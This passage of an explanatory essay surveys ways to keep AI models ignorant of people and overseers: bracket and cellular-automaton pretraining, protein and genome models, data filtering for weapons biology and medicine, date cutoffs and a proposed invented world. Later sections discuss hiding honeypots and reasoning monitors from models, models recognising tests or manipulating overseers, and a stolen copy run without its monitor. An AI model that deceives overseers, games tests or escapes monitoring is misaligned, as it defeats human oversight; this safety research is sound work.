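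The largest model in the experiment had about a billion weights. After training on roughly 30 million tokens of brackets, it needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss an ordinary model reached after 1.63 billion tokens of web text, or 33% fewer. Each token of brackets replaced about 17 tokens of text.

The effect depended on the structure of the strings. In smaller models, random strings and repetitive ones such as "123123" made the later learning of English worse. Strings with the same short-range statistics as the bracket strings, but without the rule, helped less. Even good strings did harm if the model trained on them for too long, and performance on some types of grammar question fell although the average rose. Hu and colleagues also found that the parts of the network that had learned to match brackets were later important for English grammar.

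*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses more varied data, generated by cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the state of its neighbours. Here the grids have 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and the rule for updating them is a small neural network with random weights. The program divides each grid into 36 two-by-two squares and treats each square as one token, which gives a vocabulary of 10⁴ (10,000) tokens. It also uses a standard file compressor to identify and discard sequences that are too regular. Every sequence follows a new rule, so the language model has to work out the rule from the first few grids and apply it to the next, rather than memorise the answer.

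Models with 400 million to 3 billion weights trained first on 164 million tokens of grids, then went through ordinary pretraining on web text, mathematics or code. Their final perplexity was usually 4–6% lower than that of models without the first stage. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token. A value of 20 is equivalent to choosing between 20 equally likely tokens, and a 6% improvement would lower that to 18.8. The models trained on grids also reached the other models' final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. The grids worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, nearly ten times as much data.

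The effect on practical tasks was less consistent. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share a model solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks with four attempts each, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used simpler exercises, such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or tracking a stack. A stack is a pile of items in which only the top one can be removed. If a program adds 4, adds 7, removes the top item and adds 2, the model has to list the remaining items from the top down, "2, 4". Different exercises taught different skills. For example, after training on sequences of brackets, a small model's accuracy at finding one item in a long list rose from 10% to 98%. Shuffling the exercises removed the benefit.

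In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, adding generated data equal to 0.1–0.3% of the usual training data was enough to improve the result. Models that started on this data reached the usual loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. A follow-up from September 2026, *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, trains models for 5,000 steps on the stack exercise before ordinary text. The exercise uses the model's normal vocabulary so that the whole network carries over to training on ordinary text.

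Part of the appeal is that such data might help separate reasoning from knowledge. If a model learned to reason by training on sorted lists and acquired facts later, a developer might be able to choose the facts. Evidence that the two end up in separate parts of the network is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit of this training lay in the attention layers, which pass information between positions in a text. Jiang and colleagues found the same for code, but for ordinary language the benefit lay more in the other layers, where many researchers believe models store facts.

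### Replacing some text and replacing all of it

| Experiment | Generated data | Human data still used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | About 0.03 billion tokens of brackets | About 1.07 billion tokens of web text | Same loss as with 1.63 billion |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.164 billion tokens of grids | Up to 98 billion tokens of web text | Up to 6% lower perplexity in most comparisons |
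| Jiang and colleagues | A fraction of 1% of the total | 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics | Same loss as with all of it |

Each of these models still learned mostly from human data. The generated data reduces how much text a model needs, but the remaining text covers the same subjects. A developer who uses 55% of a web collection still has blogs, arguments and advice in the usual proportions.

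How these experiments measure success also limits what they can show about knowledge of humans. Loss and perplexity on web text measure how well a model predicts what people write. A model that reaches the usual loss with less text has, on average, learned just as much about people's writing, and probably about people. Reducing the amount of text this way therefore doesn't by itself help a developer who wants a model to know less about people.

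Generated data also cannot teach a model what words mean or, as Jiang and colleagues note, directly provide factual knowledge. Before the model in the grid experiment saw any text, the researchers reset the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back, because a pattern of cells has no counterpart in English. They hope eventually to do all of pretraining on generated data and add meaning afterwards with a small, carefully chosen set of texts. A developer could choose texts that contain little about people, but nobody has yet shown that a model trained this way would be capable.

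A more immediate possibility is to train on generated data first, then on code and mathematics alone. Training on the grids first lowered perplexity on both by 4–5%, so the benefit does not depend on training on web text. Bracket strings also improved grammar, one of the areas where Petty found that too much code can hurt. No one has tested whether they could make up for missing text, and the experiments so far are small. The largest used 98 billion tokens of text, compared with up to 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3.

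To show that no human text is needed, someone would have to start with random weights, pretrain the model only on generated programs, and then have it generate its own tasks, with an interpreter checking its solutions. Minimo did something similar for elementary mathematics, where it chose from a short list of permitted steps. A programming version would have to find useful programs among far more possibilities. Even if it worked, somebody would have to translate each request into code, as with a formal prover.

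## Protein and genome models

Protein and genome sequences are another source of data produced by evolution rather than written by people, and biologists have recorded billions of them. A model can learn from these sequences without reading any text about people, and some of the resulting models are valuable for scientific research. They are the closest thing yet to Hubinger's STEM AI, although each handles only a small part of biology.

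### Learning from hidden letters

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein can be written as a string such as MKTAYIAK. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. DNA can also be written as a string, with four letters for its building blocks, the nucleotides.

In the most common form of training, a program hides some of the letters and the model predicts them from the rest. Training reduces the error

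−Σ log p(hidden letter | visible letters),

where p is the probability the model gave to the letter that was really there, and the sum covers all the hidden letters.

Good predictions require some information about folding. Suppose that positions 12 and 80 are far apart in a protein's chain but touch once it folds, held together by opposite charges. In half of the related proteins, position 12 is positive and position 80 is negative, and in the other half the charges are reversed. A model that doesn't use position 80 has only a 50% chance of predicting the charge at position 12 correctly, so its uncertainty is one bit. If it learns the link between the positions and predicts the charge correctly 95% of the time, the uncertainty falls to about 0.29 bits. The model has then learned a pattern that results from the contact, without any labels showing that the two positions touch.

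Natural sequences also mostly work, since an organism whose essential proteins fail leaves few descendants. A sequence to which the model assigns high probability is therefore more likely to fold and function. That probability is a much weaker check than a proof checker, and biologists still have to make a new protein to find out whether it works.

### Predicting a protein's shape

AlphaFold uses a protein's sequence to predict the position of every atom except the hydrogens. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that DeepMind entered in a 2020 contest. Its input includes sequences of related proteins from other organisms, aligned letter by letter. During training, AlphaFold has to restore letters in these sequences that have been hidden or changed, which teaches it links between positions.

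AlphaFold also learns from measured protein shapes. Laboratories had measured only about 100,000 distinct proteins out of billions of known sequences, so the developers had a first version of AlphaFold predict the shapes of 355,993 more. They then trained the final version from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from those predictions and 25% from the measured shapes.

People also built some geometry into AlphaFold's network. If one amino acid is 4 units from a second, and the second is 5 units from a third, the first and third can be at most 9 units apart. AlphaFold repeatedly updates its information about each pair by looking at such triangles, which helps it predict distances that are consistent with each other. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

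The contest tested entrants on structures that laboratories had recently solved but not published. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold does much worse when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

### Designing a new protein

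EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 can also design proteins. It has 98 billion weights and learned from billions of natural proteins. EvolutionaryScale converted each protein's sequence, shape and function into tokens, hid some of the tokens, and trained the model to predict them. The model can therefore start from any part of a protein's description and fill in the rest. For example, given a required arrangement of a few atoms, it can propose a whole protein that holds them in place.

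The laboratory test involved green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. A protein of this length, 229 amino acids, has 20²²⁹ possible sequences, or about 10²⁹⁸, so random search would be hopeless. The researchers gave ESM3 the structure of a few amino acids from the core of the natural protein and tested 96 of its designs. One glowed at a fiftieth of the natural brightness, although it was far from any known protein. They had ESM3 continue from that design and tested another 96. The best was about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins but differed from the closest known one at 96 of its 229 positions.

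### Reading and writing DNA

Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, works on whole genomes. It predicts the next letter of DNA, much as a language model predicts the next token, instead of filling gaps. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that Evo 2 learned from 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes and from mixed samples of many organisms. It can process a million nucleotides at once. The larger of its two versions has 40 billion weights, according to *From rules to foundation models*, a review of related models.

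Cells pack most of their DNA tightly and leave only some stretches open for use. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes using two other models to guide Evo 2 towards DNA whose open and closed stretches would spell "ARC" and "EVO2" in Morse code. Researchers at the University of Washington put the DNA into mouse stem cells, and the measured patterns matched the predictions with a score of 0.92 to 0.95. A score of 0.92 means that an open stretch had a higher predicted value than a closed one in 92% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Results were weaker on a harder task, in which only four of 24 designs were more than twice as open in one human cell line as in another.

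Evo 2 can also pick up a pattern from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers had assumed that large language models owe this ability to properties of human language. Arc Institute describes an experiment by Breslow and colleagues in which Evo 2 did better at it than language models of similar size from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Like the results from brackets and cellular automata, this shows that at least one general skill can develop without human text. But Evo 2 can't read a request, so nobody could use that skill for a task such as planning a bus network.

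### What the data contains about people

Evo 2 trained on human DNA, so it has learned something about human bodies. Arc Institute reports that it distinguished harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with more than 90% accuracy. Although genes have some influence on temperament, the model trained on genomes without records of behaviour, so it could not learn which sequences go with which behaviour or what persuades people.

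The data also reflects what people chose to study. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that laboratories had by then solved structures covering only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Biologists tend to work on proteins that matter in disease or are easy to handle. These choices partly shape AlphaFold's predictions, because its training favours the shape most likely to appear in the public database of solved structures. If proteins of a certain type usually appear there with a metal ion attached, the predicted structure will tend to have room for the ion.

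ESM3's training data contains slightly more human material, because its descriptions of protein function include keywords that people invented, such as the names of enzyme families. These keywords show how biologists classify proteins, but they contain no information about human psychology, and a model could hardly use them to work out what a reviewer would approve of.

Feedback need not add much knowledge of humans either. EvolutionaryScale improved ESM3 with a method similar to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the scores came from the model's own assessment of its designs. The company suggests using laboratory measurements in the same way. A reward based on whether a protein binds would teach a model little about its overseers beyond what they choose to measure.

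### What people still have to do

People chose the goal of making a new fluorescent protein, supplied the core of a natural one, measured the brightness of ESM3's designs and picked a faint one to continue from. Kumar and Garrabrant had suggested this arrangement, in which people turn a useful task into one that doesn't refer to humans. It works well here because green fluorescence is easy to specify and measure.

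The models also have gaps within biology. DNA folds into loops and larger domains that affect which genes are active, and a stretch of a million nucleotides can contain many of them. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) tested whether Evo 2 had learned about this folding. The model could not distinguish the sequences that organise the folding from matched random ones, and it did not reliably generate sequences that would fold correctly. Another team adapted Evo 2 to such problems by adding laboratory data on how genomes fold.

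Designing a drug involves many such narrow steps, and specialists traditionally spend weeks or months per target moving results from one program to the next. Developers now use general language models for that work.

### Adding a language model

An early case is the Virtual Lab, a team of language-model agents with roles such as lead scientist and critic. It used protein models, including ones from the ESM and AlphaFold families, to design 92 nanobodies, which are small proteins that work like antibodies. According to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’*, two of the nanobodies bound to the spike protein of recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. The human researchers wrote about 1% of the words in the team's discussions.

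Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a larger campaign to design small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Two versions of Claude, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, ran it in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, with the work divided as follows:

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing 16 target proteins and writing instructions of about 30,000 tokens | Anthropic's researchers |
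| Choosing where on each target to attach | Claude |
| Proposing shapes and sequences, and predicting how they would fit the target | Specialised protein models, run by Claude |
| Deciding which designs to improve and which to submit | Claude, using the specialised models' scores |
| Approving access requests, keeping the computers running and ordering the designs | Anthropic's researchers |
| Making and testing the proteins | Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience |

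One of the 16 targets clumped together in the laboratory and gave no usable results. On the other 15, Adaptyv Bio counted 354 successes among 1,320 designs, or 26.8%, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical. Claude succeeded at least once on 14 of the 15 targets. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, its success rate was 35.1%.

The protein models in this campaign contained no more knowledge of people than before, but the system as a whole had all of Claude's knowledge. It could also use that knowledge, because Claude had access to the internet and connections to Gmail and the office messaging service Slack. There was no sign of trouble from any of this, and attaching one protein to another does not require knowledge of psychology. But Claude needed language to follow the instructions and read research papers, and its knowledge of people came with that language.

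Because the knowledge of people is in a separate component, a developer can limit what that component does, for instance by preventing it from sending messages, or leave it out and go back to human specialists. Using specialists might slow the work more than it lowers the quality. Biohub (2026) reports that 36–88% of small binders designed with its protein models attached to their targets. Claude also used one of those models, ESMFold2, to help filter its designs. The two sets of results are hard to compare because success depends so much on the target; Claude's rates ranged from 0% to 90%.

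General models have also begun to do the specialised models' part of the work. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory test, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. This is below the 19% that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, originally reported, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网, 2026). GPT-6.2 designed the shapes in OpenAI's test, but specialised models still supplied the sequences and chose which designs to send to the laboratory.

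On a computer benchmark, a newer internal OpenAI model met the design requirements 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Laboratory tests have not yet confirmed this advantage. If they do, developers will have less reason to maintain separate biological models, and those that contain no knowledge of people could fall out of use simply because a general model is more convenient.

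### Leaving viruses out

Evo 2 is also an early example of developers deliberately withholding knowledge from a capable model. For safety, its training data excludes viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. Arc Institute reports that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, as intended, and that its attempts to generate proteins from these viruses were "effectively random".

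It is harder to judge how much excluding the viruses from training hurt Evo 2's performance on other tasks. Its result on BRCA1 suggests that it could learn a good deal about human genes without them. Measuring the effect would require comparing Evo 2 with a second model trained the same way on all the data, and Arc Institute gives no such comparison.

Later studies questioned how long the effects of filtering would last once anyone can download and modify a model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* calls its effectiveness unclear, and *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* treats its robustness as an open question. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model and that others can recover it.

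This casts less doubt on the claim that a protein model lacks knowledge of psychology. Viruses use the same genetic code as the rest of life, so a genome model learns a lot that applies to the excluded viruses from the genomes that remain. Protein sequences give a model no similar start on learning how people think. In a language model's training data, however, psychology is as closely related to the remaining text as viruses are to other genomes, and it is harder to find. Genome databases label each sequence with its organism, but a forum thread about late buses has no label showing that it also contains information about what annoys people.

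## Filtering people out of a text corpus

Web text isn't labelled by subject, so a developer who wants to remove a subject needs a program that can recognise it. The best evidence on how well this works comes from filters for medicine and weapons-related biology. Both subjects take up much less of the web than text about people does, and both have a technical vocabulary that makes them easier to recognise.

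### From a definition to a retrained model

Suppose the bus planner's developer wants to remove everything that teaches a model how to persuade. The developer first has to decide what counts. An advertising handbook clearly does and a timetable clearly doesn't, but a forum thread in which one resident talks another out of signing a petition could go either way. The developer then collects examples of both kinds and uses them to train a classifier, a small model that scores how likely a document is to teach persuasion. The developer chooses a threshold, deletes every document that scores above it, and trains a new model from scratch on what remains.

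Lowering a filter's threshold catches more of the unwanted text but also removes more harmless text. Recall is the share of the unwanted text that the filter catches, and precision is the share of the removed text that was unwanted. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 web pages are about persuasion. With a high threshold, the filter might remove 40 pages, 36 of them about persuasion, for a recall of 72% and a precision of 90%. With a low threshold, it might remove 120 pages, 49 of them about persuasion. Recall rises to 98%, but precision falls to 41%, and the developer loses 71 harmless pages instead of four.

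### Weapons-related biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied these steps to biology that could help someone build a weapon. Most of the team came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. As a fairly harmless stand-in for that biology, they used the material behind WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. Their labelled examples were 24,453 papers on the subject and 66,360 on general biology, which the test's creators had already collected.

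Papers alone would have made poor training examples for the classifier, because the same knowledge also appears on the web in lectures, news and exam questions. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers in these forms and a larger one label about 75,000 web documents. The team trained the classifier on 198,184 documents in all.

The pretraining data contained about 410 million documents, so the filter first ran a quick check against a list of 6,178 technical terms. It kept the 91.6% of documents that contained fewer than two of these terms. The weaker versions of the filter passed the rest to the classifier, while the strongest version deleted them. In a test made up largely of biology papers and other acceptable documents that resembled unwanted ones, the list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. The version of the filter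 that used the most computing power added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The unfiltered model answered 43.0% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and the model with the strongest filter answered 35.4%. Guessing would give 25%. When the researchers scored each answer separately, so that the models could not compare the options, the unfiltered model got 36.3% and the filtered model got 24.4%, which is no better than guessing.

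The gap between the two formats probably arises because the answer options contain hints. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer gets 46%, and the team had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without reading the question, so some hints evidently remained. A test of a psychology filter would have the same problem, since a good guesser can often pick the most sensible-sounding answer about a person.

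Filtering had little effect on other abilities. The average score on four tests of general knowledge, language and everyday reasoning fell from 56.1% to 55.5%. A model whose filter used the classifier in the last stage of pretraining scored 57.9%, mostly because of one language test. The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on papers about it, more than ten times as much as models that had the knowledge removed after training. They could still use such facts when a prompt supplied them.

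### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. The researchers compared six kinds of classifier. One used a "canary" model specialised in the dangerous material. If the canary predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did, the document was probably about weapons.

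The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Its answers to WMDP questions served as the harmful examples, and its answers to ordinary science questions served as the harmless ones. Sonnet was also the most accurate classifier on these examples, but it cost too much to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model was almost as accurate. When the researchers combined the two classifiers and trained a new model on the filtered data, it did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the ones Sonnet wrote. A developer filtering for persuasion would face a larger version of this problem, because a model asked to write about persuasion will produce textbook cases and leave out examples like the petition thread.

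Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced accuracy on the dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. The modest effect is hard to interpret because even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing.

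AI companies reveal little about their own filters. OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of its open-weights model (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that companies could afford such work but are "incredibly secretive" about it.

### Removing single tokens

Deleting whole documents discards harmless text and still misses short passages in the documents that remain. GPT-2 (2019), for example, was trained on English documents but learned some basic French because a few of them quoted French sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore tested removing individual tokens. Given the sentence "The 14 now leaves at 7.40 because parents complained", such a filter could remove the last three words and keep the departure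 time.

The researchers wanted to filter out medicine but keep biology. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can describe in words. They found 600 features that responded to medical content. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The second rule helped label whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a classifier that needed less compute to imitate these labels. It used the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.

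Rathi and Radford tried two ways of removing a token, neither of which trains the model to predict it. The first leaves the token in the text, and the second replaces it with a marker showing that something is hidden. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages filtered in these ways and compared them with models trained on the unfiltered pages.

One of their measures is the compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to match the filtered model's error on medical text. For the largest models, this was about 3% when the filter removed documents and less than 0.015% when it replaced tokens. This measure slightly overstates the effect of token filtering, which directly prevents the model from learning to predict the filtered words. Medical exam questions are a fairer test, and the models trained on filtered data scored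 close to chance on two sets of them.

The token-filtered models answered common health questions with statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not. For any given loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens harmed performance in biology less than removing documents did.

| Study | Models | What they lost | What they kept | Effect of scale |
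|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | 36.3% to 24.4% on weapons-related biology, without visible options | 56.1% to 55.5% on general tests | Only one size tested |
| Chen and colleagues | One "medium" size | 33.7% to 30.8% on weapons questions | No significant drop | No comparison reported |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion weights | Near chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology, none in other subjects | Stronger in larger models |

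Only the token experiment shows how the effect of filtering changes with model size, and it found that filtering worked better on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time on models that anyone can download, but to stop working as models become more capable. The largest models in the token experiment are tiny by current standards, so it cannot show whether filtering will keep working on more capable ones.

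Accurate labels also matter a great deal. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their labels, even a small increase in errors made a good filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the filter's threshold, but this removes far more text, up to half of all tokens in one experiment. The model then learns almost none of the unwanted subject and can still learn much about other subjects from the remaining text, but it performs worse in all areas.

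### What text about people contributes

Unlike medical text, text about people makes up a large part of the web. Experiments that removed or reduced other large parts of a corpus can help estimate how much removing it would harm a model.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. They then trained nine more, each with one group of sources left out, and tested all ten on 27 sets of questions. The table shows some of the results, relative to the model trained on everything.

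| Removed | Share of the data | Common-sense questions | Average of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sources | 1% | −3.5% | +0.4% |
| Books | 7% | −6.5% | −2.7% |
| Academic papers | 13% | −1.1% | +0.2% |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −5.9% | −1.2% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −5.8% | −0.1% |
| General web pages | 27% | −8.0% | −4.8% |

Books and general web pages contain the most information about people, and removing them did the most harm. But removing biomedical papers or code lowered the common-sense score almost as much as removing books, which is odd if models learn common sense mainly from text about people. Each row covers only one model, so differences of a few per cent may be noise. The averages are more informative, and they suggest that removing a large source does less harm when the remaining sources cover the same topics.

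Longpre and colleagues also filtered a web corpus for toxic language, such as insults and threats. Their strictest filter removed 39% of the text, and the average score fell by 2.7%. A filter that removed the lowest-quality 54% raised the average score by 0.7%. In principle, then, developers can remove 40% of a corpus without much harm to performance, at least for a small model. But neither filter targeted text about people, and plenty of it remained.

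The toxicity filter had another drawback. The more toxic text it removed, the worse the model was at recognising toxic text. Similarly, removing text about manipulation could make a system less able to manipulate people but also easier to manipulate. For example, a bus-planning system trained without such text might not recognise that 300 identical letters in the public consultation came from one taxi company.

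Wettig and colleagues measured social reasoning more directly. They changed the share of each topic in the training text to improve scores on two general tests, then trained models with a billion weights on the resulting mixtures. The average score across nine tests rose from 51.6% to 53.7%, but the score on Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations, fell from 49.9% to 47.8%.

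The educational filter FineWeb-Edu, which removes most pages about social life, had a similar effect, lowering the Social IQa score to 47.9%. Guessing would score about 33%, so the model kept most of its advantage over guessing. We would expect this if a model learns social reasoning from all kinds of pages, although the filter also raised the share of pages about politics and religion. Other mixtures raised or lowered the score by similar amounts, so part of the drop could be chance.

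None of these experiments removed all text about people. They give some reason to think that general reasoning would survive the removal of much of that text, and that social reasoning would decline slowly as long as some of it remained. A developer who wanted to remove social reasoning would need a far more thorough filter, and these results do not show how that would affect the model's other abilities.

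### What a very good filter leaves behind

The filter would have to be very thorough. Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus contains 10 trillion tokens and 40% of them, or 4 trillion, concern people. A filter that misses only 1% of this text leaves 40 billion tokens, 16 times the amount of Wikipedia and Wikibooks text used in Olmo 3's training. If only 0.1% of the corpus concerned people, the same filter would leave 100 million tokens.

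The filter would also remove text that has nothing to do with people. If such text makes up a quarter of what it removes, the filter removes 5.28 trillion tokens to catch 3.96 trillion. The other 1.32 trillion are more than a fifth of the text the developer wanted to keep.

It is unclear how much a model could learn from the 40 billion tokens. Rivière and colleagues found that the Pythia models, each trained on about 300 billion tokens, could not infer what a character thinks in false-belief puzzles. If 40% of that text concerned people, those models were trained on about 120 billion tokens about people, so 40 billion might not be enough for even simple theory of mind. But a larger model can learn more from the same text, and false-belief puzzles measure only one part of psychology.

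The missed tokens would also be concentrated in text that shows how people think without discussing it. A classifier easily spots a psychology textbook or a biography, but it is more likely to miss an error message, a set of exam questions or the minutes of a planning meeting. Removing single tokens would catch some of these cases, but the pattern of removals would itself give the model information. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an ordinary model could. A model trained on text with markers in place of words about people could learn that something acts in the world and leaves traces in timetables and budgets, even if it never learned what that something was.

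Filtering worked on biology, but earlier attempts to make models safer by filtering out toxic text gave mixed results, and some of the filtered models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

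A filter could probably remove much of the precise knowledge about people, such as facts about particular persons, sales scripts and the results of persuasion experiments. Everyday psychology is harder to filter out because a model learns it from a large share of all documents. Bengio and colleagues conclude that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Manipulation is a behaviour, and the psychology behind it is broad but not a separate domain, so both are poor targets for filtering. Anthropic, describing modules that imitate filtering, also warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

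### Text about AI and its tests

Knowledge of overseers looks like a much better target for filtering. A model learns about reward models, benchmarks and hidden tests from a small number of documents full of distinctive terms, much like those on virology. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or cheat during training. Rathi and Radford also suggest filtering out material about honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and about monitoring a model's written reasoning. They expect their results to extend to such text but did not test this.

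A second reason for removing text about AI is that a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI might come to behave like the AI in them. Rathi and Radford cite several works on making such "self-fulfilling" text rarer, including Tice and colleagues (2026). This filtering targets a tendency rather than knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to handle tendencies badly. A developer should therefore judge the two aims separately. A filter might hide how a honeypot works but have little effect on whether the model tends to cheat, or the reverse.

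Filtering cannot remove all knowledge of tests, even in theory. Benchmark questions often resemble ordinary school exams, so a model that has read exams could recognise a test without having read anything about AI. Reinforcement learning then teaches it more about whatever grades its answers. A model that knew nothing about AI safety could also do little to help with safety research, which was Hubinger's main reservation about STEM AI.

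### Text from before a certain date

A developer could remove most text about language models without a classifier by using only pages from before these models existed. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of the web that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. The 2013 version predates the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, by four years. A model trained on it could learn about robots and chess computers, but not about how developers train or test today's chatbots.

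Longpre and colleagues found a modest loss in performance when the pretraining data and the test came from different years. They fine-tuned each model on news, Twitter and science tasks from various years. Models with 1.5 billion weights lost an average of 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test, even after fine-tuning on data from the same period as the test. Models with 20 million weights lost only 0.08, so the loss may be greater for large models. These tasks do not measure the loss of knowledge about recent science and software, which would matter more to most developers.

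A cutoff based on when a program collected each page is reliable, because a page saved in 2013 cannot mention anything that happened later. Models trained only on historical writing lack this protection because their training text is selected by publication date, which can be misleading. A web copy of an 1890 city guide may include a modern introduction, a librarian's note about the scan, and footnotes on streets renamed after later wars. A few such pages are enough for a model to learn that those wars took place.

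Leaks of this kind are at least easy to detect, because the developer can ask the model about events after the cutoff and look for correct answers it could not have guessed. However, a cutoff date does not remove knowledge of human psychology. A model can learn about jealousy, flattery and wounded pride as well from a nineteenth-century novel as from a modern one, so a historical corpus can leave out information about the model's overseers while still giving it a rich understanding of the people it might manipulate.

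### An invented world

A proposal from June 2026 goes much further and would replace human text entirely. Today's models would write a complete and consistent description of a world quite unlike this one, and developers would train a new model on it. The new model would not know that it is an AI in a laboratory or what its overseers are like. For real work, developers would give it only the facts it needed. A second model would watch its internal activity and stop it as soon as it began to suspect that its world was staged.

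The most common objection is that knowledge is connected, so a clever system that had learned all of physics except relativity would detect that its theories didn't fit together and could work out the missing part. According to the proposal, this applies when something is left out of a description of the real world, because the remaining facts indicate what is missing. Gaps in an invented world would not lead the system to anything useful. Each new model could also help repair inconsistencies in the invented world before the next model trained on it.

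That answer is weaker for psychology than for geography. The models that write the invented world have learned from human text, so its inhabitants will probably argue, flatter and take offence as people do. If they did not, the new model might not understand a request from a real person. The proposal acknowledges that a model could reconstruct the real world from traces of human writing in the invented text, and that this would be disastrous for the plan.

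In a small experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers on dangerous biology so that they were false, and mixed the results into the training data of filtered models. One version changed the papers subtly and the other radically. The team hoped the models would learn wrong answers, but training on the false papers often raised their scores on the real test. The team suspects that text resembling biology was enough to help the models exploit hints in the questions, and that papers rewritten one at a time did not form a coherent set of false beliefs. An invented world would have to be far more consistent, across every subject.

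Training one model on an invented world also does little good if other developers keep training theirs on the real one, and asking them all to stop would mean asking them to give up almost every current use of AI. The proposal includes a partial workaround in which a weaker system that knows the real world translates problems into the invented one. For the bus planner, that system would have to turn streets and passengers into something in the invented world, then translate the routes back. Kumar and Garrabrant's idea of restating useful tasks without reference to humans has the same difficulty, but here everything else would have to be translated too.

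The protection would also depend on keeping the model's weights secret. A thief could run a stolen copy without the monitor and tell it about the real world.

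## Removing knowledge from a model's weights

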